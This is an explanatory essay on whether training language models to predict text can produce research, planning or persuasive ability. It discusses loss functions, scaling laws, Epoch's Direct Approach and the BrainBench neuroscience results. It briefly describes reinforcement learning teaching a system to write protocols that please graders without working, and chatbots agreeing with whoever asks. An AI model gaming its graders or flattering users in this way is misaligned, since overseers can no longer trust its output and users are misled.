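# Does learning to predict text teach a system to do research, plan or manipulate?

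## The argument that predicting text does not teach a system to act

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. To build one, developers feed a vast body of human writing to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They change the weights until the network predicts well how each passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start this way, and so do the AI agents that write software or analyse data.

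Researchers disagree about what a system can learn from predicting text. Some argue that it learns to produce text a scientist or strategist would plausibly write, but not to make discoveries, carry out plans or influence people. Others reply that a system can only predict such text well by modelling whatever produced it, including the writers' reasoning. The answer affects both forecasts of what larger models will do and decisions about where to look for danger, since a system that can only write like a strategist is less dangerous than one that can carry out a strategy.

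### From a prediction to an action

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a laboratory protocol might contain the line "Heat the DNA sample to 95 °C for two minutes." In training, the model receives the line up to and including "two" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give "minutes" 0.70, "hours" 0.10, "full" 0.05 and all other tokens a combined 0.15 (these figures are made up). The correct token is "minutes". A separate program, the optimizer, then computes which weights to change, and by how much, to make "minutes" more probable next time, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining, the first stage of building a modern system, repeats this process over trillions of tokens. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

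The penalty that the optimizer tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.70 on "minutes" costs 0.36. Had the line read "two hours", the probability of 0.10 would have cost 2.30.

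Suppose that after a given passage, people write token v next in a fraction q(v) of cases, and the model gives v a probability p(v). The model's average loss is then −Σ q(v) log p(v), which is lowest when p equals q. The best possible predictor therefore matches how often people write each token. If one protocol in ten contains "hours" by mistake, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which ones do, the best predictor gives "hours" a probability of 0.10.

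A sampling program turns the model's list of probabilities into text. It picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a protocol. To get actions, developers add another program, called scaffolding. It looks for commands in an agreed format, such as a web search or an instruction to a laboratory robot, executes them and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. The essay *On the future of language models* describes scaffolding that would let a model draft a plan in several stages and call separate copies of itself to carry out each stage.

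In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes pretraining as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Someone who listens to a speech predicts the sounds to come, but speaking requires commands to one's own mouth, and there is no direct way to translate predicted sounds into those commands. Byrnes notes that people do copy each other, but because they want to. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. In pretraining, the observation that "minutes" came next makes the network more likely to output "minutes" in that place, without any motive. So a predictor can act, but by default it acts as the people in its training text did.

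### What three kinds of training reward

Suppose a laboratory wants a system that writes protocols for copying DNA. Pretraining rewards the system for predicting the next piece of text, whether it comes from a journal, a student handout, a forum post or a novel. It rewards the system as much for predicting a failed protocol in the training text as for predicting one that worked.

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce people's recorded choices, with no signal about how those choices turned out. The laboratory could record every step its best technician takes over a year, including the days when she throws a sample away and starts again, and train the system to choose the same steps. These records would be richer than published protocols because they cover the work itself. The system would still be scored on whether it agrees with the technician, even where her experiment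 went wrong. Pretraining is imitation learning to the extent that the text records people's choices, and Byrnes treats it that way.

In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts, and training adjusts it according to how well each one scores. For example, the system writes a protocol for copying DNA, a robot carries it out, and the score is the amount of DNA copied correctly. The score doesn't depend on how well the protocol reads or whether anyone has written it before. But the system must sometimes succeed at the start, or there is nothing to reinforce. It also learns whatever raises the score, so if chemists grade the protocols by reading them and no robot runs them, it learns to write protocols that chemists like.

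### The argument in premises

Nobody seems to have set the argument down in one canonical form. Put together from its various defenders, it runs roughly like this:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for giving high probability to the token that came next in existing text.
2. Existing text leaves out most of the process by which people make discoveries, form plans and win others over.
3. The reward does not depend on whether what the text proposes would work.
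4. Discovery and strategy often need an unusual continuation, and acting means continuing from situations that the system has itself produced. Pretraining practises neither.
5. A system acquires only the abilities that its training rewards.
6. Therefore a model that has learned only to predict text can write like a scientist or a strategist, but cannot do what they do.

Few people dispute the description of the loss. Most of the disagreement is over premise 5, which is false if "rewards" means "rewards directly". At OpenAI, Alec Radford trained a model to predict the next character in a database of 82 million Amazon product reviews. According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, the model learned to track whether a review was angry or happy with state-of-the-art accuracy, although he had not designed it to do so. Knowing a review's mood helps predict its next character,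 so the loss rewarded the ability indirectly.

Premise 5 holds only in a weaker form, that a system acquires the abilities its training rewards directly or indirectly. The argument then depends on whether the abilities behind research, planning and influence also improve prediction, and improve it enough for training to produce them. Telling an angry review from a happy one is very different from running an experiment, and there are four largely independent reasons to doubt that training which teaches the first can also teach the second.

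### Four reasons for doubt

The "missing process" objection is that published text records finished work and leaves out most of the thinking, failures and tacit skill behind it. For example, a lab protocol may list two minutes at 95 °C but leave out the weeks somebody spent trying other settings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made this point in 2022 in his list of "AGI ruin" arguments (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more). He wrote that words trace only the surface of human thought and that what lies underneath cannot go into any dataset. He concluded that copying what people write would probably never be enough, on its own, to make a system powerful.

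Yudkowsky made one exception: a system might become powerful enough to contain an inner intelligence that figures out the humans behind the words, though he would no longer call that imitation of human thought. This is close to what the other side expects, and he later argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, which the next section discusses. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the alignment team at the AI laboratory DeepMind gave their views on his whole list, and this passage was among the most controversial items. One member mostly agreed with it but found it misleading, because typical plans do not assume that the system is imitating human thought. Another thought that the answer depends heavily on definitions.

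Byrnes does not think that fuller records, such as laboratory notebooks or recordings of meetings, would be enough to solve the problem. In the discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks, even if the prompt also included the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who invented the matrix. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, but the model's weights stay fixed, so it must process the whole unfamiliar subject afresh at each new token, in a limited number of computing steps.

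One commenter agreed that current models would fail but disagreed that the obstacle is permanent. The commenter argued that whatever a model works out while producing one token can go into the text and become input for the next, and that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations it can use later. Nobody has run the experiment.

The missing-outcome objection is that training on prediction rewards a system for matching the text, whether or not what the text proposes would work. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). In his view, a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. It learns from cases like "here is a situation, and here is what a person did", and he argues that nothing in those cases defines a right thing to say. Sutton considers knowledge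 to be something a system can check against the results of its own actions.

Patel objected that next-token prediction itself involves predicting and then updating on surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel then cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation. But he held that a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world from that world.

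His distinction between words and the world is less sharp than he suggests, because a great deal of text reports outcomes. A paper that describes a protocol usually also reports the yield, and a model that predicts the yield well has learned something about what happens to DNA at 95 °C. But the model isn't corrected on protocols it writes itself. Published outcomes are also an unrepresentative sample, since failures are seldom published.

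One doubt, about typicality, is that the most probable continuation is the usual one, while discovery and strategy often need an unusual one. Newsio's *Why current AI models won't make scientific breakthroughs* (2025) quotes Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that a scientist is looking for something "surprisingly unlikely, but actually is true". He had earlier told Fortune (2025) that models are good at giving plausible answers but poor at asking original questions, which he considers the harder part of science. Critics of AI in business make a similar complaint about strategy.

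Sampling produces unlikely tokens as well as likely ones, and a sentence that is rare in all of human writing can become probable after a page of the right data and reasoning, so the complaint is too simple if taken literally. But most unlikely continuations are wrong, and the loss does not distinguish the few that are true. *On the future of language models* argues that even an ideal predictor, one that matches the true distribution of human writing exactly, would probably do badly with radically new science. A text that begins to describe such science is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced world, and a good predictor will continue it as fiction or a mistake.

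The last doubt is that a system that acts must continue from situations it has produced itself, including its own mistakes. In pretraining, the model always predicts from text in the corpus. If it guesses wrongly, the training program discards the guess and continues from what the author wrote. In use, no author's text replaces a wrong guess. *On the future of language models* explains that the model produces one token at a time and adds each one to the text it works from. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 times in 100. If its errors are independent and it never repairs one, it completes a hundred steps without error in only 37 percent of attempts.

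It may do worse than that. Once a protocol contains a gross error in its third step, the most likely continuation may contain more errors, since authors who make one such mistake tend to make others. But models can recover. Patel describes a model that is working on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach was wrong and starts again with another. If models do this reliably, the 37 percent is too pessimistic, but he was describing systems as people use them, which have had further training after pretraining.

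### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who share these doubts draw either the weak conclusion that good prediction does not guarantee the ability to do research, plan or influence anyone, or the strong conclusion that prediction cannot produce that ability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning drew the strong conclusion in a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. According to Mitchell, he claimed in 2023 that a network that learns to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. He has since added that these models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which is consistent with the weak conclusion.

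If a base model predicts text well but fails at a task, the failure supports the weak conclusion for that task. It is only slight evidence for the strong conclusion, because a larger model or a better prompt might succeed. A single success by a base model would refute the strong conclusion for that task, provided the answer was not already in the training text. This condition matters in practice. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

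The strong conclusion could also rest on a proof of limits on what a network can compute. *On the future of language models* gives the example of finding the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one, which a model would almost certainly get wrong if it had to answer in a single pass through the network. But this limit applies only to a single pass. A model that writes out its working gets many passes, and the essay accepts that these could add up to a lot of thinking.

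The essay takes a position between the two. Base models get their abilities by emulating human writing, so their progress should slow near the level of the best humans. Going well beyond that level would take scaffolding or further training towards some measure of success. If that is right, prediction might well produce a competent researcher but not one far better than any human researcher who has written.

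### Why today's products cannot settle it

Asking a current chatbot to do research would not test the argument, because developers follow pretraining with post-training, which covers all later training on demonstrations, human ratings or checked results. To provide ratings, workers choose the best of several answers from the model, and developers use those choices in further training. Mitchell concludes that ChatGPT and similar programs "are not simply language models". If a chatbot does the research well, the reason may be post-training, where results did count.

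It is just as hard to tell whether learning to predict text causes a model's failures. Newsio also reports Wolf's complaint that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is a poor trait in a scientist. Mitchell says developers train models to be friendly and encouraging, so post-training is at least as likely as prediction to cause this tendency.

How much each training stage contributes depends on how one measures it. Byrnes gives what he calls a somewhat made-up example, the chance that a model outputs a correct proof of a difficult theorem. It is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human or AI ratings, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Byrnes infers that competent output from current models is 99 percent a matter of imitating people. On his own figures the share is nearer 95 percent,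 since pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance rises. But to someone who needs the proof, post-training makes the difference between a nearly useless system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and a valuable one that succeeds three times in ten.

Byrnes adds that his rule of thumb may stop holding if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough. Cleaner evidence has to come from base models, from the same model measured before and after each stage of training, or from systems that have learned only by imitation.

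### "A job, not a species"

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the argument's mistake comes earlier, in the step from how a system was trained to what the system is. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction. According to a neuroscience theory called predictive coding, the brain organises itself during a lifetime by constantly predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors. Alexander considers this a close analogue of next-token training. A child really does learn addition, even though this happens partly because addition helps the child predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

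His machine example is research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how the model predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, because a line break is a token. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating such shapes. The model learned this way of counting during training, though nothing in the loss specified it.

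Alexander's reply shows that a system trained to predict tokens may do more than look up likely ones, so the crude form of premise 5 should be dropped. The four doubts are harder to answer this way, because they concern what the training text contains and what the loss rewards, and both influence which devices get built. His comparison with the brain also doesn't resolve a difference that Sutton emphasizes. Much of what a brain predicts follows from its own movements, so the results of an action can correct a wrong expectation about it, whereas the tokens in a training text stay the same whatever the model predicts. Alexander allows that differences between the tasks that shaped people and models may matter, and this looks like one of the larger ones.

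## Text that is harder to predict than to write

People who think that a language model can only imitate often add that it cannot outdo the people it imitates. If human beings wrote all the training text, the reasoning goes, the cleverest of them set the ceiling. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* treats this as a common argument, and its author admits to having been confused on the point for a long time. An influential reply comes from Yudkowsky, who had doubted a year earlier that copying human writing could make a system powerful. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and often a much harder one. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models.)

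### What a predictor has to work out

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote this line only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, which takes a few seconds. The model reads from left to right, so it has to predict "89" from "8633" alone, and it can only do that reliably by finding the factors. This is easy for such a small number, but nobody knows a practical method for primes of several hundred digits, and Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage it. He makes the same point with hash functions, which scramble a text into a short string. Anyone can compute the string quickly from the text, but a model that receives the string first would have to break the function to predict the text.

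Results sections of scientific papers are a more ordinary example. A chemist who writes "the yield was 82 percent" reads the number off an instrument, while a model has to work it out from the earlier parts of the paper. News stories pose the same problem, because perhaps no human is clever enough to predict the day's events. The model has to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow", a phrase Yudkowsky borrows from Sutskever.

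Other texts are hard to predict because they took a long time to write. A writer may spend days revising a paragraph, while the model must predict each token in a single pass, which Yudkowsky estimates at perhaps 200 steps of computation. But this example also counts against his argument, because the single pass limits what the network can do to meet the extra difficulty, and part of that difficulty may remain as loss.

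Yudkowsky also considers human error. A person makes a slip in arithmetic without trying, but an observer must know a good deal about her to predict which slip she will make. An actress who could predict the slips would make them on cue when playing that person, and the audience could not conclude that the actress was bad at arithmetic. Similarly, a model that continues a student's muddled protocol with more muddle may be able to write a good one.

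Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that a real model would work like the actress. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to run the faulty procedure that produces it, and random errors are as unpredictable as lottery numbers. A model with limited capacity might then contain only the student's confused reasoning. But the model also has to predict the protocols by competent chemists in its training text, so it probably learns both, and which one it uses will depend on the prompt.

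How hard a text is to predict depends largely on the order of its contents. If the line of primes read "89, 97, 8633", the model would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, granted that a model that predicts each event from its causes can do no better than the process that produced the events. But texts often give the outcome first. For example, an abstract may report a yield of 95 percent before the methods section gives the settings that achieved it. A model that predicts the settings well from the yield has learned something close to planning, since a chemist can type in the yield she wants and read off the settings.

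Shlomi's extreme case is a text that lists the outputs of circuits before their inputs. A perfect predictor of such texts could solve a huge class of puzzles whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. He was almost certain that no GPT would become such a predictor, and he attributed this to the limits of real networks and training methods, not to the loss function. The clearest tests of whether a model can outperform the people it learned from come from chess programs trained on human games.

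### What all the authors know together

The pseudonymous researcher janus had argued more broadly, in the essay *Simulators* (2022), that a model can learn from a collection of texts what no single text contains. Suppose a hundred laboratories each publish the yield of the same reaction at a different temperature. No laboratory has seen the whole curve, but a model that has learned something like it will predict all hundred yields better than one that has not, and can also estimate the yield at a temperature nobody tried. According to janus, the upper bound on what a dataset can teach is "not the most capable trajectory, but the conditional structure of the universe" that the records jointly imply. A trajectory here is one recorded sequence of actions, such as one author's work.

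janus's essay calls the trained model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. The model is like a law of physics, and the characters are like the things it governs, whether engineers or rocks. The same model can write an expert or a fool, depending on the prompt, and neither character shows what the model has learned. Yudkowsky's post rejects the word "simulator" as well as "imitator", but he and janus both deny that a model's ability is limited to that of the best author it learned from. janus adds that the model's knowledge may not be easy to extract.

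*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that this difficulty is severe. Its test case is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Even if a model had worked out the solution, continuing the prompt with it would be a bad prediction, because nobody had solved the problem when people wrote the training text. Pretending that the prompt comes from a 2050 textbook doesn't help either, because sentences like that come mostly from discussions about prompting or from very strange forums.

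Training on questions and answers makes the model predict a different author, but that author is not omniscient either. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* concludes that a user might have to put so much information into the prompt that she would almost have derived the answer herself. It acknowledges that researchers might instead read such knowledge directly from the network's internal states.

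Even an ideal reasoner can't always recover causes from text. In the example of the hundred laboratories, suppose those that ran the reaction hotter also used a different enzyme. The papers then can't show whether the heat or the enzyme raised the yield, however many of them a model learns to predict. An experimenter can find out which by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The essay makes the general point that many hypotheses about what produced a body of text fit it equally well, and that scientists run experiments to rule some of them out.

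These objections narrow janus's claim considerably. A collection of texts implies less than the whole truth about the world, and a model may not express what it has learned. But the objections don't limit a model to what the best author knew, since it can still learn the curve for the hundred laboratories, which no one author knew. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* leaves open how far models can go in combining what different authors knew, but found them "surprisingly poor" at it compared with what a person with all of human knowledge in her head could probably do.

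### A hard task and a good performance

Yudkowsky's boldest claim, which drew most of the criticism, is that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human. He called this "naked mathematical truth". Kulveit replied that the brain's task of predicting sensory input has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a job that requires a brain to predict the results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. If both tasks are unlimited, neither is harder in the limit.

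Kulveit reads Yudkowsky as comparing a task with a level of performance. "Predict the internet" is a task, while "being a human" means doing a human's tasks about as well as humans do. A fair comparison would set a required score for both, and then neither would be clearly harder, because people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 would fail to live a human life.

*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that people did consistently worse than even Fairseq-125M, a small network of roughly the size and quality of OpenAI's first GPT. This suggests that models reach human level at prediction very easily. Training went on rewarding improvement well beyond that level, and models did improve beyond it. But a model like Fairseq-125M is nowhere near able to write a sound scientific paper, so predicting text better than people do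 is quite different from doing better than people at the things the text is about.

Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, accepted most of Yudkowsky's conclusion but objected that the difficulty of a perfect score is weak evidence about a system that is far from one. He imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has achieved nothing, since anyone can do that by playing at random. Kulveit drew a comparison with people who try to predict winning lottery numbers. They have a strong incentive to succeed, but we can infer almost nothing about their abilities from that incentive.

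Yudkowsky answered that he had been replying to one argument, that training an AI only to imitate human text can't make it smarter than the text. He agreed that the claim would be false if it compared the two tasks in the abstract, both performed perfectly, and said he had not meant it that way. In a later exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter proposed reading the sentence as "harder than doing the task only as well as a human does", and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. Another commenter explained the point in terms of training, saying that a model with human-level abilities would still get a lower loss by improving.

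Read this way, the claim is correct but modest. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* summarises it as saying that success at predicting text need not be closely related to the intelligence of whoever wrote the text. One reviewer in 2024 complained that the post's title and last line make a bolder claim than the one it argues for, and recommended Cleo Nardo's post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.* instead. The reviewer also called the question "academic in 2024", because developers by then trained models on much besides human text. The question is still relevant to how much of a current system's ability pretraining could have produced.

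Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. The loss alone isn't enough to tell. He proposed comparing two forecasts of the same news story, one where the model predicts the outcome directly and one where it continues the text of a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability consists of copying steps that people have written down.

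He expected each method to do better in some respects, because models have picked up tacit knowledge about news that people lack. But he thought copying the human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work. Insofar as he is right, the missing-process doubt becomes more serious again, since a model can only copy the steps that were written down.

### How little one result is worth

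Even if training never stops rewarding improvement, the reward can be small. Suppose a paper of 3,000 tokens reports whether a drug shrank tumours in mice. A model that cannot work out the result beforehand gives yes and no a probability of 0.5 each, so its loss on the answer is −log₂ 0.5, which is 1 bit. (Loss is in bits when the logarithm has base 2 and in nats when it is the natural logarithm; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A model that predicted the answer with certainty would have no loss there. Averaged over the paper's tokens, this 1-bit advantage is about 0.0003 bits per token. The model gains it only once, because any competent model can copy the result when predicting the discussion after the paper has stated it.

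The true figure may be lower or higher. Journals mostly publish successes, so a model can do fairly well by always predicting that success is likely. If nine in ten papers report that the drug worked, a model that always gives this a probability of 90 percent has an average loss of 0.47 bits, and knowing the result removes only that much. Knowing a numerical result reduces the loss more. If every whole number from 1 to 100 seemed equally likely, knowing the exact percentage saves 6.6 bits.

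Even so, mundane improvements can lower the loss by as much or more. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation that saves 0.001 bits per token saves 3 bits over the same paper, three times as much as the yes-or-no result, and it helps with every other text as well. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gives the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". The loss gives "rainy" and "capital" the same weight as "Kenya", although a human examiner would care whether the model knows the country.

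There is still some incentive to learn to predict results. A million such papers contain up to a million of these bits, and a general skill at predicting results would save some of them on every paper. Once a model has learned punctuation, spelling and common facts, more of the remaining reductions in loss also depend on difficult skills. So a large enough model, trained on enough papers, might well learn to predict results. But a model can lower its average loss for a long time without this skill, and nobody could tell from a change of 0.0003 bits per token that it had begun to understand tumours.

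### Calculating how good is good enough

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to calculate how low the loss would have to be for a model to do a human expert's work. Both were at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch calls their method the Direct Approach. An autoregressive model produces each token from those before it. They call AI transformative if it would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

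Their starting point is a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learned from. They took theirs from Hoffmann and colleagues, who had fitted it in 2022 to the losses of many models:

L = E + A/W^α + B/D^β

Here W is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which a larger network or more data can't reduce, because people don't always write the same thing after the same words. The other two terms together are the reducible loss. With the values Epoch uses, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, making the network ten times larger divides the W term by about 2.2, and training on ten times as much text divides the D term by about 1.9.

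According to this equation, a model of finite size never reaches E, so it never matches human writing perfectly. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore asked how closely a model must match it, and introduced a judge who must decide whether a text comes from a human expert or from the model. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", an idea they trace to Alan Turing's imitation game. On this assumption, if a judge cannot tell the model's software or papers from an expert's over a long enough stretch, the model must be at least about as competent as the expert.

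Consider first an ideal judge, who knows exactly how probable each token is under both hypotheses. Suppose that at some point in a protocol human experts write "minutes" with probability 0.8 and the model does so with probability 0.7. If "minutes" comes next, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If another token comes next, the odds usually fall. In text that a human did write, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

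Δ = Σ q(v) log (q(v)/p(v))

per token, where q and p are again the human frequencies and the model's probabilities. Statisticians call Δ the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is also exactly the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, so the scaling law's reducible loss is an estimate of it.

If the judge starts at even odds, the log-odds after k tokens are about kΔ, and the number of tokens needed to reach given odds is roughly

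k ≈ ln(odds)/Δ

With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token and a target of 10 to 1, k is 2.30/0.01, or about 230 tokens, which is a long paragraph. Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula, which also counts cases where the judge is misled and stops at the wrong answer, gives about 190. They call the number of tokens a judge needs the model's k-performance. The loss gives this number only for text written by humans. For text written by the model, the sum has to be weighted by the model's own probabilities. The loss does not measure that sum, though the excess loss is close to it when the model is nearly right.

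Human judges are much slower than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human updates in the same direction but less, by a constant called the slowdown factor. Epoch AI later used a median of 53 for this factor, from a poll of its own staff. At 53 times 230 tokens, an expert could read about 12,000 tokens before becoming suspicious enough to tell the model from a scientist. Epoch AI puts a typical scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, so the model in the example could pass for a scientist for about two papers.

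The scaling law also gives an estimate of how far a real model is from that point. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and their equation gives it a reducible loss of roughly a quarter of a nat. The rows below come from the same equation and assume that developers always choose the best balance of model size and data.

| Excess loss per token | Tokens for an ideal judge, 10-to-1 odds | Tokens for a judge 53 times slower | Computing, relative to Chinchilla |
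|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 nats | 9 | about 490 | 1 |
| 0.1 nats | 23 | about 1,200 | a few hundred times |
| 0.01 nats | 230 | about 12,000 | about a billion times |

By this arithmetic, doubling the horizon takes about 90 times as much computing, so the estimate is extremely sensitive to guesses about the judge. Epoch AI's poll put the slowdown factor between about 10 and 290, a range that changes the required computing by a factor of several billion. The required horizon is also uncertain, with a default range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

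Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow the range. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for being right about 90 percent of the time. When Epoch AI built its later forecast, it still had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell the two apart.

### Why it is an upper bound

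The result is presented as an upper bound on the computing required, because a system can be competent at a task without being indistinguishable from a human. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make. Copying a scientist well enough to fool an expert means matching her style, her favourite phrases and her typing errors as well as her science. A laboratory that only wanted the science could probably get it with less computing, and post-training on checked results might be one way to do that.

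The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far beyond the models that researchers fitted it to and applies to the task in question. Epoch AI acknowledges that the law comes from general internet text. More training on forum posts could lower the average loss on such text while leaving a model's predictions of scientific papers almost unchanged. Epoch AI also calls its parameter choices "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

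In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach "elegant" and recommended publishing it. He asked for the result to be labelled more clearly as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling law holding and on several further assumptions. He noted that a formula with so many adjustable constants can fit past data too easily, but he was more worried about whether the law would continue to hold.

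Sempere was also irritated by the slowdown factor. A judge who knew that she updated too slowly could correct for it, and he thought people are more likely to update in the wrong direction on some evidence. Evidence also doesn't accumulate steadily when a model's output is almost always convincing but occasionally contains an error that makes its origin obvious, such as the badly drawn hands in early AI-generated images.

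Sempere's most interesting doubt is about text that contains new discoveries. To apply the judge's formula to language, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that text is ergodic, meaning roughly that averages over one sufficiently long text match averages over all texts. Sempere wondered whether this assumption fails for text with new discoveries. He also asked which texts the average should cover, because a model's training data does not include papers that scientists have yet to write. He was unsure how much this mattered, but those future papers are exactly what people want the forecast for. A model might match past papers very closely and still have a much larger excess loss on the papers of the next decade.

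Epoch AI has since built the method into a larger forecast that adds trends in investment, hardware and algorithms. In July 2023 it changed the model to account more explicitly for the Direct Approach giving an upper bound. The model now moves the estimates closer to 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying the gap, measured in factors of ten, by 5/7, so an estimate of 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI still describes the bound as "soft", and thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few factors of ten too high if networks that predict the next token remain the dominant approach.

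With its published settings, the forecast gives a 57 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 and an 85 percent chance by 2050. Epoch AI warns that these numbers are not the authors' overall views, but its *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* puts the chance at only 47 percent by 2043. The gap shows how much forecasters adjust the calculated result using their own judgment. The forecast's last listed update, in March 2024, only switched off the interactive controls.

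### Convincing papers and true papers

The assumption that indistinguishability implies competence is weakest where a judge cannot see the difference that matters. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argues that getting better at prediction makes a model more truthful early in training but not later, because the model then learns to predict people's false statements in ever finer detail. A perfect predictor of scientific papers would report nonexistent effects and make misprints as often as published papers do.

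A model can also be far less reliable than the scientists it copies and still pass. Suppose a model writes papers exactly like a good chemist, except that it guesses each paper's yes-or-no result at random. Suppose also that someone who understood the chemistry perfectly could work out the correct result from the methods section. An ideal judge would reject the papers with wrong results, about half of them, but a human expert who doesn't know how the experiments would come out would reject none. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge any tools and unlimited time, so she could repeat the experiments in a laboratory. But their slowdown factor describes a judge who notices all the evidence slowly or notices only a random share of it, not one who always misses the same kind.

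A low average loss would not reveal the problem either. In a paper of 3,000 tokens, guessing the result at 50/50 odds adds about 0.00023 nats per token to the average loss, one forty-third of the 0.01 nats in the example above. A model could therefore reach that level, and its text could pass for a chemist's over the length of two papers, without the model having learned which experiments work. To test this, researchers have to withhold the results and ask the model to predict them.

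## Predicting the results of experiments

A base model assigns a probability to any passage of text, so researchers can test its predictions without asking it a question. If it has learned how experiments turn out, it should assign a higher probability to a paper with the true result than to the same paper with a false one. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test based on this idea.

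### Neuroscience abstracts with a false twin

Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023. They kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases" or by switching the roles of two brain regions. They also changed any later sentence that would have revealed the change.

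Luo and colleagues ran the pairs through 15 language models of the time, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, some base models and some post-trained for chat. They computed each version's perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the cross-entropy loss per token. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. BrainBench tests prediction almost directly, because it uses the same quantity that pretraining reduces. It also avoids the problem that a paper's result makes up only a tiny part of the loss, because the two versions share nearly all their text, so most of what the model gains from punctuation, spelling and common facts cancels out.

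The models chose correctly in 81.4 percent of cases on average. A group of 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience judged nine pairs each, including some written by GPT-4. They were right 63.4 percent of the time on the 200 human-written pairs, or 66.2 percent counting only answers from the fifth who rated themselves most expert on a given pair. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones. Base models beat their chat versions by about three percentage points, so post-training can't explain the result.

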